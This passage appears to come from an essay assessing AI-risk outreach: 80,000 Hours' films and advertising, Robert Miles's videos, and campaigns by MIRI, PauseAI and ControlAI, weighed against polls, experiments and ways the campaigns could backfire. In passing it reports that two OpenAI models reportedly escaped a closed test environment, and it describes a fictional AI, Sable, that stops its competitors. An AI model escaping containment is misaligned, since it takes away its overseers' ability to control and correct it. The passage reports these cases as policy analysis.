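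The first film also drew complaints about what it left out. Matt Reardon criticised it for not making an argument. A commenter on Messinger's retrospective wrote that viewers needed to know that AI 2027 leaned on a disputed graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, that critics thought its modelling choices had largely fixed its conclusions, and how far it relied on its authors' intuitions. The commenter also thought the film implied more agreement among experts than surveys had found. Rapid progress since then has weakened the case against expecting AGI soon, but viewers in 2025 still needed to know how much of the scenario was guesswork.

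Messinger and Floyd acknowledged part of this in March 2026. They felt that the first two films had approached their central message too indirectly, and wanted the third to present at least one complete argument for the danger of losing control of AI. The third film included interviewees who disagreed about the book, and the presenters explained where they agreed and disagreed with its authors. The team also thought its earlier films could have made the next steps clearer, so it created a web page directing viewers to further reading, training or job openings.

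The third film still simplifies or cuts several plot points from the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI. 80,000 Hours explains on its website that it did this to fit the story and the main arguments into 40 minutes. One commenter under Messinger and Floyd's post found Sable's motives and its way of stopping competitors unclear. Another, Jacob Peacock, thought the film might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the team had tested it on viewers. Simplifying a film's argument may therefore help it reach more people but leave them with less to act on.

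All these critics already knew a good deal about the subject, so their complaints are evidence about the films' content rather than about what ordinary viewers learned. Surveys could measure what viewers learned. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, reported that the group had surveyed people who saw its media work, including some YouTube videos. On average, 22% had changed their minds about whether AI was such a threat and had not changed back. A similar survey of AI in Context's viewers could also cover what they thought the argument was, how certain they thought it was, and what they planned to do.

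### What adverts bought, and what Robert Miles's videos did

80,000 Hours' marketing shows how a growing audience can be a poor guide to value. Its $4.8 million advertising campaign reached hundreds of millions of people, and its newsletter grew from about 171,000 subscribers at the end of 2021 to about 563,000 by the end of 2024. In February 2025, 80,000 Hours received another $2.7 million for marketing on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*. 80,000 Hours reported in its review that the campaign's results met or exceeded expectations on average. The campaign's weakness emerged only in the 2025 analysis of promising users.

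80,000 Hours still pays to reach people. In *Open position: Marketer* (2026), it gives a yearly budget of around $2 million, twice the level planned in 2025, and says it aims to scale up quickly over the next few years. The marketer's duties include checking whether the results advertising platforms report match what people go on to do.

The best evidence for video comes from the people Miles has influenced. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. If his videos brought only those three into the field, each career cost about $330,000 using the original $1 million cost estimate, or about $100,000 if his roughly $300,000 in grants were the only cost. The videos probably influenced more careers than that, since Abramovitch spoke to only a few dozen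 people, but some of the three might have entered the field anyway.

The sample was also far from random. Most of the people Abramovitch asked were at a workspace and a regular social event in San Francisco, where interest in AI safety was common. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was for years almost the only YouTuber devoted to the subject, so people in the field were likely to name him first. The answers show that videos can lead people into AI safety, but not what share of viewers enter the field.

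These results are compatible with the adverts' disappointing performance. Many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, whose audience already liked technical problems, and they could follow his work for years. People don't choose to see adverts, and most watch for only a few seconds. AI in Context's viewers did choose to watch, but YouTube drew them from a much broader public. They most resemble Miles's audience if they subscribe, return for later films and have the skills AI safety needs. 80,000 Hours could begin to find out how many do by asking everyone who applies for advising or reports a new job whether they had seen the films, and whether they were considering AI safety before they watched.

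## Winning public support: the case for mass campaigning, and how it could backfire

Most people who watch a film about AI risk will never change jobs because of it, but they can vote, talk to friends and write to their representatives. In the November 2026 piece for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin argues that the public could collectively affect the outcome even more than the AI companies do. Politicians fear being blamed for a disaster, especially one that voters had warned them about. If enough people put AI risk near the top of their concerns, the argument goes, governments would slow AI development or make companies take more care.

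This justifies more mass outreach only if the outreach makes people care more than they would have anyway, and politicians respond. Governments also have to be capable of slowing AI and pick measures that reduce the danger.

Governments probably do have the means. Wiblin points out that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need machines worth tens of billions of dollars, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, a strategy page from an international protest group, names the companies: Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies TSMC's lithography machines. A halt at any one of them would stop the industry. Governments have this leverage only as long as the most advanced systems need so much specialised hardware.

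Politicians' willingness to act is more doubtful. PauseAI concedes that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow AI development, because leading in AI brings economic and strategic rewards. Wiblin thinks that stopping a race to superintelligence would require AI risk to be a country's top priority, or at least its second or third.

Wiblin lists seven projects for people who can't switch careers. The first is to tell friends and colleagues candidly about their worries, and another is to write to, call and visit elected representatives. Wiblin also wants them to post their views online, because bot accounts are making opposition to regulation look more popular than it is. Correcting that impression requires a large audience, because there are too few professionals to do it alone.

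### Three campaigns and their results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set out in its 2024 communications strategy to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Policymakers and their staff were its main audience, but it thought that targeting them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, since elected politicians want to please their constituents. MIRI chose blunt language because it expected ordinary political compromise to produce laws too weak to help. It decided against investing in protests and planned a short book for general readers, with an online reference for the details.

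The book came out in September 2025 and sold well. PauseAI's British branch defers to MIRI for draft treaties, and MIRI's Malo Bourgon has testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk. MIRI has therefore reached both the public and lawmakers, but no major power has adopted the shutdown it wants.

PauseAI relies on volunteers, who protest, lobby and recruit. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a London march in February 2026 that drew about 300 people, roughly half of them from a partner group concerned with AI's existing harms. The UK branch also proposed and helped organise a parliamentary debate, and one MP has tabled an amendment it wrote. Its best case for having changed anyone's behaviour involves Google DeepMind. More than 60 UK politicians signed the branch's letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and Google later gave the UK's AI Security Institute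 pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only evidence that the letter caused this change is the timing.

PauseAI UK doesn't regard persuading more of the public as its comparative advantage. Other groups already spend heavily on mass communication, and it expects recruits to come mainly because of progress in AI. It has about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked. If PauseAI UK is right, many people will become worried about AI without much help from films, but there are too few people to organise them.

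ControlAI combines mass outreach with lobbying. ControlAI (2026) reported 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total, and over 160,000 messages from constituents to US and UK lawmakers. By March 2026, its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers. In Britain, 125 parliamentarians had signed its campaign statement by 5 May, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is much weaker than the global ban on superintelligence that ControlAI advocates.

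ControlAI's supporters led two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote.

The British figures also allow a rough comparison of mass outreach with targeted persuasion. UK subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, which by themselves won an estimated five to ten signatories, or one per thousand emails at best. Among politicians who were not already supporters, nearly half of those briefed by staff later signed. About three people did most of the briefing. A private briefing resembles an advising call more than a film, so ControlAI's success in Parliament is mainly evidence for targeted persuasion. However, the emails may have made some MPs more willing to accept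 a meeting, and the estimate of their direct effect would not include this. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

### When politicians respond

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is a better precedent for mass pressure. From 2005, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. But by 2005 most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and more than 100 organisations backed the campaign. Campaigners have also won without such broad agreement. *Go Mobilize*, a historical study of protests against genetically modified crops, credits the protests with a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s.

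Against these cases, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post in favour of public campaigning, cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions. The study found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy, while organised interests had a substantial effect. The post argues that money works best on technical questions that few voters notice, and that votes count for more once an issue is prominent. US gun control is a counterexample, as the post acknowledges. AI companies are also well placed to win on issues that get little public attention. The UK government recorded at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies over the five quarters to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

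In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). A very similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Coxon's argument was not new, but two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment that summer, and more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies had signed a letter about pacing development.

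Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Britain had a bill to ban it too. Neither bill is law. Campaigners had helped create the conditions for these bills, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents and the resignation. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research nonprofit Palisade Research, thought the field now had plenty of research and needed communicators. Ladish had recently appeared in a viral video with Sanders.

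### What more awareness would add

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, while 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). A film that only argues that AI is moving too fast would tell most viewers something they already believe.

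The poll doesn't measure how much they care, because respondents could call as many aims important as they liked. About as many gave the same answer for protecting workers. What people mention unprompted is a better test of salience. When Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, an estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change. A year earlier, in the United States, 59% had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more.

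These older surveys fit Wiblin's view that the issue lacks salience, although the events of 2026 may well have raised it since. Wiblin expects further incidents to make people suddenly more worried. Outreach would then be most useful for providing what incidents don't, such as an explanation of why systems escape control and a specific demand to make of a representative. Even voters who rank AI first may not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between the parties or gave other answers.

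### Experiments on beliefs and actions

Short messages can change what people say about AI risk. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video. Videos had more effect than articles. The researchers didn't measure how long the change lasted, but they cited earlier work in which about half of such effects persisted.

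*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger shift among 89 people at a Harvard event on MIRI's book. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. However, they had chosen to attend and were already very worried, and the study had no comparison group. Those who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found only a slight trend towards greater concern when AI experts read short texts on AI safety, too weak to establish an effect. Films for newcomers may therefore change more minds than material for specialists, but newcomers have less power to act on what they learn.

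Getting people to act is harder. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned some to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The other two reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. Across the whole survey, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about one in fourteen of them, or 3% of all respondents, did.

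The statements dealt with jobs and the economy, so the result may not apply to films about extinction. But it's a reason not to judge a campaign by what people say they intend to do. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that how much a conversation with a chatbot changed people's attitudes did not predict how much it changed their behaviour.

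Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, including human extinction, and compared 11 arguments, as it explained in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of readers who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so people will take a small step if it is easy enough.

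In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also found that extinction was the least mobilising subject in a test with 1,063 people, while jobs and harm to children were the most mobilising. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to connect a distant catastrophe with their own lives. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI's effects on society.

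These results are a problem for AI in Context, whose most popular film is about superintelligence. The subject can draw millions of viewers but move few of them to act. 80,000 Hours could start with the harms people already feel, but it might then build support for measures that do little about the risks it considers greatest. Local opposition, mostly over power, water and noise, held up more than $156 billion of planned US data centres in 2025. ControlAI refuses to back data centre moratoriums because it thinks they don't address the risk of extinction.

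Concern about one harm can nevertheless lead to broader rules. In Britain, the death of the teenager Molly Russell first drew attention to harmful posts on Instagram, then to the platform's design, and helped produce the wide-ranging Online Safety Act. A campaign can also link familiar harms to larger risks itself. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants rated messages as they heard them. Conservatives and liberals both responded well to an account that began with jobs, children and data centres, moved on to the OpenAI escape, and ended with catastrophe. Warnings from company chiefs did not convince the conservatives, but the real incident did. The ratings show which wording participants liked on the day, but not whether they acted on it afterwards.

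### How campaigning could backfire

Warnings about AI's power can also attract people and money to developing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. This was a serious drawback when few investors had heard of AGI, but it is a much smaller one now that companies plan single data centres costing more than $100 billion, because a YouTube film is unlikely to tell their backers anything new. Governments in countries without leading AI companies may still have more to learn, and some could respond by starting their own projects.

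The same message could intensify a race between the United States and China. A government that sees superintelligence as a decisive weapon may want to build it first. President Trump has already resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. ControlAI describes superintelligence as a national security threat and wants countries to treat it as they treat nuclear proliferation, but officials could accept that it is a threat and still ignore the call to stop its spread. Wiblin replies that a treaty would suit both countries if both came to see the danger. If China did not, Wiblin suggests briefings, concessions and threats, with sabotage as a last resort. Threats and sabotage might convince China to hurry. The AP-NORC poll is somewhat reassuring, since slightly fewer than half of Americans put a high priority on competing with China, far fewer than wanted AI kept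 under human control.

AI could also become one party's cause, as climate policy has. Majorities in both parties currently think AI is developing too fast, but the share is higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%), and the Sanders and Casar bill came from the left. ControlAI and PauseAI UK both try to stay non-partisan. Battiston and colleagues found that the statements they tested brought opinion closer together, because optimists moved most after reading the pessimistic statement and pessimists moved most after reading the optimistic one. But those statements came from a fictitious politician, and voters may react differently to the same words from Trump or Sanders.

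Protest also risks alienating people. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a UK experiment comparing 2,573 people who had just read a news article about disruptive climate protests with 649 who had not. Reading about the protests mostly improved attitudes to the environment. AI protests have been much less disruptive, so this evidence suggests that a backlash is not the main worry.

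A frightened audience might give up, but this doesn't seem to have happened at the Harvard event. People's estimates of the danger rose steeply there, yet 96% afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. In a field test of climate messages on 350,000 people, urgent wording worked better than polite wording, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The researcher advised showing people why the problem matters and telling them what to do. But those messages asked for local action, and viewers may find it harder to believe that an email will affect superintelligence. Films that end with a credible request are less likely to leave viewers feeling helpless.

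Failed forecasts could damage campaigners' credibility. A viewer who remembers a film built around AI 2027 may feel misled if 2028 arrives without superintelligence, even if the scenario's creators never presented the date as certain. 80,000 Hours has already moved its own date, and critics could use any further change against it. None of the experiments here followed an audience through a missed prediction, so the size of this risk is unknown. Alarm can also fade without a failed forecast. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years in Seismic's surveys. Campaigners can reduce the risk to their credibility by giving date ranges and relying more on past incidents, but they would lose some of the urgency that helps attract film-makers to the forecasts.

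### Career advice and the AI companies

Targeted advising can also backfire. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too relaxed about AI taking over from people, to lead the opposition to the industry. Career advice could strengthen those ties. An engineer who joins a company's safety team may make its models less dangerous but also easier to sell, and respected safety staff can reassure politicians who would otherwise intervene.

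The counterfactual test applies to harm as well as benefit. An adviser who suggested the job did little good or harm if the company would otherwise have hired someone just as good, but more of both if the engineer was hard to replace. So the shortage of experienced people that makes advising look valuable also makes a bad placement more harmful.

Coxon's resignation is evidence for the other side, because it shows that people inside the companies can become unusually persuasive witnesses. Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Few outside campaigners could have said that with the same authority. But advisers can't count on a placement turning out this way.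 Most employees never speak out, and until they do, their ordinary work helps the company.

The two approaches can also undermine each other. If 80,000 Hours tells millions of viewers that AI companies are endangering them while its advisers send people to work there, some viewers will doubt its sincerity. It can answer that it wants both better safety staff at the companies and stricter regulation. That answer would be more convincing if it published a breakdown of placements by employer and role, and checked a few years later what those people had worked on.
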